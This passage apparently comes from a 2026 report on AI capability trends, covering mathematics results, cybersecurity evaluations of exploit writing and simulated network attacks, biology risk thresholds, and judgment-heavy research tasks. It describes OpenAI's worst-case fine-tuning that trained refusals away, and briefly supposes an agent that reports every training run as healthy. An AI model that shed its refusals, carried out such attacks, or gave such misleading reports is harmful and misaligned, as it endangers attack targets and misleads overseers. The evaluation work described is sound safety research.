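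FrontierMath extends the sequence towards research mathematics. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the test, and a program can check each answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, and Tier 4 contains 43 exceptionally difficult ones. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on Tier 4 in late 2025, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% the following March. Digital Applied (2026) reports a score of about 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model.

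Part of the rise between March and June came from repairs to the test. On 12 June Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors (19 of the original 50 in Tier 4 and 128 of the original 300 in Tiers 1 to 3), and every model's score went up. If GPT-5.4 Pro got no credit for any of the flawed problems in March, it solved about 61% of the sound problems in Tier 4 and 87% in Tiers 1 to 3. The model may therefore have already been past 50% on both levels, but it would still have reached 50% on the lower tiers first.

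OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, which could have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on those problems with its scores on problems that Epoch AI withheld. The model did worse on the withheld problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (42% against 52%) but better in Tier 4 (55% against 25%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign that access inflated the scores.

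### Open problems in 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that contest problems are puzzles with known answers, so success at the Olympiad did not show that models could do research. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians tested research ability more directly with First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions they had never published. No language model came close to solving all ten, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to a second set of ten problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that answers to seven of them passed. That is the combined total for four AI systems, so each may have solved fewer.

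The open problems left by Paul Erdős show some of the steps in between. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of that help was finding forgotten solutions in the literature. In many other cases models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two a model produced an original proof with little human input. The total alone is weak evidence of AI's effect, because Quanta Magazine (2026) counted 111 Erdős problems that had already changed status between January 2024 and August 2025.

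In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it the most significant result until then. Much more famous problems were solved in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the proof |
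|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions | OpenAI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |
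| 2 December | Some bounded operators on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space have no nontrivial invariant subspace | Anthropic |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a proof in Lean. Alpöge's proof was also in Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A committee of outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November. That proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open late that month. Computer proof checkers also accepted the invariant subspace result described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

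Individual successes are a poor measure of the overall rate of progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) judged that mathematics had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark, so it counted solutions to problems from existing lists. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) took a similar approach with a much larger list, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

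Even so, models solve only a minority of the open problems they attempt. OpenAI's model made progress on 9% of the about 4,000 problems behind its October results. Leech and colleagues count 63% of those results as full solutions, which puts the rate of complete success at about 6%. Open problems also become a harder test over time, because the solved ones leave the list.

### Whether the easier levels came first

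Models passed the levels in the expected order, but the intervals shrank. They passed the Olympiad level ten months after AIME, FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 eight months after that, and Tier 4 no more than three months later. By June, Fable 5 scored about 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, too close to distinguish the two levels. A threshold of 88% for both would have put Tier 4 first, but the gap is smaller than the value of a single Tier 4 problem, which is more than two points.

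The levels also overlap, because a model can solve its first problem at one level long before it solves half the problems there. The best published Tier 4 score was 38% in March, and OpenAI's unit distance result appeared in May. Open problems vary widely in difficulty, and a developer who tries thousands of them can announce hundreds of results at a pass rate of 9%. Someone who expected original research only after models had mastered Tier 4 would have had little or no warning.

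The usual order held even for the Riemann hypothesis, where a weaker result came before the full one. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, have real part 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, and a different company proved the full hypothesis 45 days later. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving the weaker statement without also proving the hypothesis.

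Combinatorics lagged in 2024, when AlphaProof failed both combinatorics problems at the Olympiad, and general models missed another in 2025. The lag did not last, since the unit distance conjecture belongs to combinatorial geometry, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, includes a result in extremal combinatorics. This favours the explanation that combinatorics was awkward to translate into Lean, and counts against the idea that it needs an ability language models lack.

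Counterexamples are a minority of AI's research results in large samples, even though they looked like the easiest kind for AI because a program can often check one directly. They made up 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples were more prominent in the early headlines. The unit distance result came in May, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* records announcements in late July that two more conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old. Counterexamples may therefore have come first with earlier models, but if so, general proofs caught up within months.

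### Choosing problems, writing proofs and crediting earlier work

People still choose most of the problems that models work on. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) says the usual procedure is to find an open problem that a respected mathematician has publicised, paste it into a model with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Preparing a problem can also take substantial human work. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine explains that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could attempt it. Because developers have mostly asked models to solve problems from lists, there is almost no evidence on how well models choose problems, a skill that mathematicians value highly and for which nobody has a verifier.

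Readable writing clearly lagged. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for years, called the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing", in messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford also found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, as quoted in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026).

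The models may be better at explanation than these papers suggest. When Moshkovitz asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper. Alpöge's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later, which is more than 200 times shorter but still far from pleasant to read. As with AlphaProof, training against Lean does not reward good writing.

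The record on crediting earlier work is also poor, but some of the responsibility lies with companies. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof. Landymore reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of essentially stealing their work on Navier–Stokes. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases. Ignorance of the literature seems an unlikely cause of the poor crediting. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated OpenAI problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative".

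Mathematicians who can prove hard theorems usually have these skills too, and a student learns to write a clear proof long before producing an original one. Models acquired these abilities in the opposite order. But a model can find a proof that Lean accepts without being able to write clearly, so the harder skill did not arrive before one it depends on.

### Other skills over the same period

Every well-measured general skill improved at least a little while mathematics improved. The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert questions across many subjects, was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Models also got better at reading clocks and operating computers. The weaker skills mostly started improving late and improved more slowly.

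GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it can be to identify what a model has failed to learn. Despite its near-perfect score on FrontierMath's top tier, it came last on *Humanity's Last Exam* among the models in OpenAI's own comparison, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them, its score depended on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between steps. A tester who saw only the first figure could have concluded that the model's mathematical ability had advanced ahead of this kind of reasoning. The model also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

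Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt argued, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that models' mathematical abilities might stay uneven. The solutions since then cover most areas of mathematics, so the gaps between subfields have shrunk faster than that title suggests, though the gap between proving theorems and the rest of a mathematician's job has lasted longer.

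### How much targeted training explains

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning improved mathematical skill, but o1 also thought for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Longer thinking also complicates the 2025 Olympiad result. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that lengthening the model's thinking from minutes to hours had brought "surprising gains" late in the project. The researchers also described their reinforcement learning as general. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three people spent two months on the final push, using methods meant to improve reasoning in several domains. Willison quotes a researcher who said that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad. That rules out narrow preparation for one contest,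 but it doesn't show how much of the general training was mathematics.

By 2026 some results took far more computation than others. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, about a century of agent time, while the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The later figure shows that most of these problems no longer need long searches, so the model itself must have become much stronger. But pretraining may have contributed as much to that as reinforcement learning, and OpenAI credits both for Astra.

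Lean, a formal proof tool, supplies rewards during training. After training, it can also pick out the correct proofs from many failed attempts, which raises the number of announced results without improving the model. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the October problems.

Human guidance has varied just as widely. OpenAI's first attempts at First Proof involved human prompting that broke the challenge's rules, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, and the company later switched to a simple automatic strategy. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For the October results, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

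Companies have disclosed even less about training, but OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, 11 days before it announced the result. Within another two weeks, the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. The training presumably built on an existing model, since 11 days is very short for training a new one. Someone who tested OpenAI's models once a month could have missed the whole change.

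Separating the causes would require training two copies of the same model, one with mathematics among its reinforcement learning tasks and one without, and giving both the same thinking time, tools and prompts. Academic groups have made similar comparisons with small models, but no company has published one for a model that can solve open problems. Targeted training probably explains much of why models improved at mathematics before work that is harder to check, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much later these results would have come without it.

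## Cybersecurity and biology: hazardous skills and targeted training

Cybersecurity skills, like mathematical ones, are easy to check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, someone hides a short piece of text in a deliberately flawed computer system, and an attempt succeeds only if it retrieves the text. A program can score thousands of attempts, so developers can train the skill directly. Much of biology can't be checked this way, because testing a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory. If ease of checking largely determines which skills improve first, hazardous skills in cybersecurity should have improved ahead of those in biology, and perhaps ahead of the easier cybersecurity skills that testers watch.

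### From apprentice to expert tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cybersecurity skills since 2023. Each of its "narrow" tasks tests a specific skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in a website. AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines four levels: a technical background with little security knowledge, apprentice (about one to three years' experience), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten).

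Models reached these levels in the expected order. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023, and that the best models averaged about 50% two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The suite has few expert tasks, so the gap between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

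Models reached a 50% success rate on apprentice tasks by late 2025 and on expert tasks by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out. The true gap may be longer than about five months, because AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two upper levels but only 2.5 million on the two lower ones. The levels also overlapped, as in mathematics. When a model first solved an expert task, the best models were still failing about half of the apprentice tasks.

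People using these models now need less experience too. RAND's human-participant study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that most novices could not solve the harder challenges in 2025, even with eight hours and a leading chatbot. With 2026 agents, people with no security expertise can solve all of them.

### Estimates of the growth rate

AISI also measures models' time horizons on its narrow tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% success had shortened to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

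Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made a separate estimate from 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An earlier estimate, from June 2025, used five existing benchmarks and allowed one attempt at each task, according to Peters (2025) in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*.

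| Estimate | Success rate | Period covered | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | – | About 5 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 |

In all the estimates, the horizon doubles in months and has grown faster since 2024. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the newest models Lyptus tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were also above its trend lines, with horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

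The horizons depend heavily on the test conditions. The rise from six minutes, the best horizon in June 2025, to three hours doesn't measure eight or nine months of progress, because the tasks and the rules both changed. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured.

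By May the narrow tasks had become too easy to show how far the leading models had advanced. AISI has six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit, but it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. A tester who ranked tasks by length would expect models to master them in a different order from one who ranked them by expertise, because a long task can consist of routine steps and a short one can depend on knowledge that few people have.

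### From single tasks to whole networks

An attack on a real organisation requires many skills in succession. To test whether a model can combine them, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment.

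Models completed their first expert task up to a year before any model completed a full range. They were completing some expert tasks in 2025, when the AISI trends report still found low success rates beyond the first stage of an earlier range. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 also finished the range within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10 in May.

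The interval was much shorter when measured by reliability. GPT-5.4 had passed 50% on expert tasks by March 2026, and in May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved later in its development) had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. These results were about two months apart, or slightly more if another model passed 50% on expert tasks before GPT-5.4. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

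Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones, but a small improvement in component skills could explain why it finished twice as many. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 in 10. A tester could hardly measure that difference on single steps. On Cooling Tower, the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, before the industrial equipment became relevant, so its failure had little to do with the range's speciality.

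In open-weight models, which anyone can download, the ability to carry out whole attacks also lags behind single skills. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

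None of these networks had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that models can attack small, weakly protected networks, but not how well they would do against an actively defended one.

### The steps within a single exploit

Some newer benchmarks score the stages of a single task separately, which gives a closer view of the order in which capabilities appear. In ExploitBench, models try to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and it gives credit for 16 intermediate capabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress on the middle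 stages, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the engine's main internal barrier. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model gained full control in the standard set-up, though one did so in two cases with proprietary software around it.

This order was nearly unavoidable, because each stage usually builds on the ones before it. But the stages followed one another so quickly that the middle ones gave little warning. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by the 24th of that month Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos, according to the company's system card for Mythos Preview. Nobody could have used ExploitBench to watch for the middle stages, because it appeared only after Mythos Preview was announced.

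Models also became good at finding software flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that models before Mythos Preview were already very good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had used several other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, and it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws found in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. A surge in spending could have produced much of that rise without a better model.

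### A break from the trend or a continuation

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Much of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was special arose because some early tests used a weaker checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

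The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, takes the opposing view. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told a committee of the US Congress that the new models followed a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. Meserole also pointed out that AI systems had been finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software since 2024.

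Both readings can be right, because they concern different skills. Meserole's evidence covers software repair and the discovery of flaws, where Epoch AI also found that earlier models were strong. The jump was in writing exploits. The clearest measure of it is ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, on which Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and Mythos Preview did so in 157. SWE-bench scores could hardly have risen by such a large factor, since the maximum is 100%. Even so, going from 80% to 93% removes about two thirds of the failures, which is a bigger step than "slightly above" the forecast suggests.

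Later results don't settle whether the faster pace has continued. In June, Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests. These modest gains look more like a single step up than a steeper trend, but they come from one company's models.

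The capabilities arrived seven months early, but not out of order. Models could do what testers had measured as precursors, including completing narrow tasks, triggering known flaws and finding new ones, before they could reliably write exploits or carry out complete network attacks. A tester following these precursors would have known what was coming but would probably have expected it later in the year.

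### Whether Anthropic trained the skill

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance*. The company attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the sharpest rise in a hazardous skill on record came from transfer rather than targeted training.

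That would be surprising, because training in the transfer experiments usually improved other skills much less than the trained one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of operating a computer by typed commands, Mythos Preview scored 82.0%, 16.6 points above Opus 4.6, while successes on ExploitGym increased tenfold, from 15 to 157 of 898 tasks. An ordinary improvement in general skill could explain the tenfold increase if an exploit requires many steps. If it took ten independent steps, a number chosen only for illustration, a model's success rate on each step would have to rise from 66% to 84%. This is close to the gain on Terminal-Bench, from 65.4% to 82.0%.

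The growth rates fit this explanation too. AISI calculates from METR's data that software time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cybersecurity.

Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's account, though, because the company has not published its training tasks. Finding and fixing faults is a large part of programming, and some of those faults are security flaws, so a model could get a lot of relevant practice without anyone labelling it cybersecurity. To distinguish general transfer from this unlabelled practice, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on the same programming tasks with the security-related ones removed. Other developers do train cybersecurity skills on purpose, as Xiaomi did in its 2026 run.

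### The order of skills in biology

The same model made a much smaller difference in biology. Anthropic's system card describes a "striking leap" in cybersecurity but overall biological and chemical risk similar to that of earlier models. The company judged that Mythos Preview did not pass its higher threshold, for substantial help with new kinds of weapon, because of limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing among hypotheses. A program can't easily check these skills. The comparison is loose because it sets test scores in cybersecurity against an expert judgment of risk in biology, and Anthropic did find the model more capable in biology than its predecessors. Still, the difference fits the expectation that progress in coding carries over more to work a program can check than to other work.

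AISI's trends report gives the dates when AI models reached thresholds for individual skills in biology and chemistry. It covers models released up to October 2025, and most of its thresholds are the scores of people with doctorates or similar experience.

| Skill | When a model first passed |
|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments from a written description | Mid-2024 |
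| Writing feasible laboratory protocols | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Mid-2025 |
| Designing a DNA construct from start to finish | Not yet |

Models had knowledge before they could apply it, and they could do single steps before whole procedures. In the last row, models could already retrieve the parts of a design from online databases but failed to put them together in the right order. In cybersecurity, AISI found the same lag between single tasks and long sequences.

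Models departed from the human order only on the questions with photographs. Many of these questions involve problems that a beginner meets at the bench, such as recognising a contaminated dish, yet models matched experts on them a year later than on written troubleshooting. Written troubleshooting doesn't require looking at a dish, so the models' skills were uneven, but they weren't missing a prerequisite. The slower skill was still informative for testers, because someone without training may need help with what is in front of them.

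### OpenAI's attempt to produce the worst case

The most direct test of targeted training on hazardous skills took place before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained one version to do biology tasks using a web browser and another to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

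In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the others. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by small margins. They had also built training data for finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill furthest below expert level, but the model still fell short of the experts.

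Training improved cybersecurity performance even less than biology, although cybersecurity results are easier to check. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, all the models, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions and better ways of choosing among attempts each added at most four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the High level.

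Most of the model's mistakes had nothing to do with security, which suggests why the training did so little. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. It had already had extensive training in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, and a few hundred more challenges did not improve them much. This is good evidence that a hard skill can depend on broader skills that targeted practice doesn't build. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview got better at writing exploits once its general skills improved.

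The experiment's limits all suggest that it underestimates what targeted training can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, that their software around the model was simple, and that restoring the biology texts filtered out of pretraining might have helped. They doubt that restoring those texts would bring a quick gain, because gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that filtering. The competing open-weight models received no targeted training, so their worst case could be higher than their scores. The most serious limit is probably the amount of practice. All 264 security challenges would fill about a sixth of one training step in Xiaomi's 2026 run, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer put thousands of such tasks into the main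 training of a stronger model.

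## Checkable work compared with work that needs judgment

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not pass its higher biology threshold, partly because the model had weak strategic judgment and difficulty choosing among hypotheses. AI research needs the same skills, and feedback on them is slow or unclear. It can take months to discover that a research direction was a poor choice, and even then people may disagree about whether the choice or the execution was at fault. If training on checkable tasks also improves judgment, scores on those tasks are a fair guide to how well models do work that needs judgment. If it doesn't, models could become excellent at running experiments while remaining poor at deciding which ones to run.

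### METR's judgment tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. The researchers also gave models tasks from AI research that no program can score reliably.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

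Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence. A design can be clear, workable and hard to cheat on, and still measure nothing that METR wants to know. If designs improve but none are useful, a year of progress would not show in the count of useful designs. Interpreting a count of zero also requires knowing how often people's designs pass the same review, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too.

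In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments with ratings, which METR (2026) had also used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. If so, the ratings serve as an answer key, which evaluation design lacks, and a program can compare a model's scores with them. A developer could use reinforcement learning to train a model to score arguments, at least until the rated arguments ran out. Each attempt at designing an evaluation, by contrast, takes up a researcher's time. If ease of checking matters most, models should catch up with people at scoring arguments well before they design evaluations that METR wants to use.

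Two tasks and a verbal scale are not enough to estimate a growth rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI has published data on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing the code that serves models to users.

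*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, explains how the company measured success between January and July. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Task length was the estimated time a person would need. If the November figures come from the same method, they exclude much of the work that is hardest to check. For instance, a proposal for a new line of research seldom has an outcome that an agent can find in the records a few weeks later.

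Researchers also delegate little of that work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. That may be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do this part themselves, and the usage data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

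Much of the agents' success on longer tasks depended on human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, even though its agents still failed about half of much shorter tasks a month later. By OpenAI's definition, an intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, while the 46% figure includes only tasks that agents completed alone.

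### Whether checkability explains the difference

Agents did about three times as well at monitoring training runs as at working on serving code, the reverse of what a simple version of the checkability account predicts. A program can test serving code thoroughly by comparing the new code's outputs with the old code's and timing both. Monitoring a training run takes more interpretation, because a sudden rise in the error may be a fault or may correct itself.

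The account is stronger if it includes all three conditions that Karpathy listed: a fresh start after each attempt, many cheap attempts and an automatic reward. Serving code for a large model may run across many expensive chips inside a company's private systems. A developer can easily check one attempt at writing this code but may not be able to afford a copy of those systems for each of thousands of attempts. Agents can practise reading logs and error messages much more cheaply. OpenAI's staff report that agents are particularly good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because attendance had fallen.

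The difference could also come from the tasks themselves. Serving code has to fit into a large existing program, where one overlooked detail can make the whole change fail, but many checks of a training run have an easy right answer. If nothing is wrong in three quarters of the checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 75% of the time and miss every fault. OpenAI's success rates would be much more informative alongside the share of real faults that agents caught.

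*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to test the explanation on METR's data, but the results were inconclusive. It looked for measurable properties of tasks that could explain where models are strongest. Its starting points included Greenblatt's suggestion that agents do best at software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, and a comparison with MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks on which agents do better than on METR's own. METR had suggested that agents might do better on MirrorCode because its specifications are precise, or because companies already train on similar tasks.

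The analysis found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, and attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data. METR's older tasks were poorly suited to detecting an effect of checkability because a program scores all of them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists automatic scoring as one way those tasks differ from real work.

### Benchmark horizons and company records

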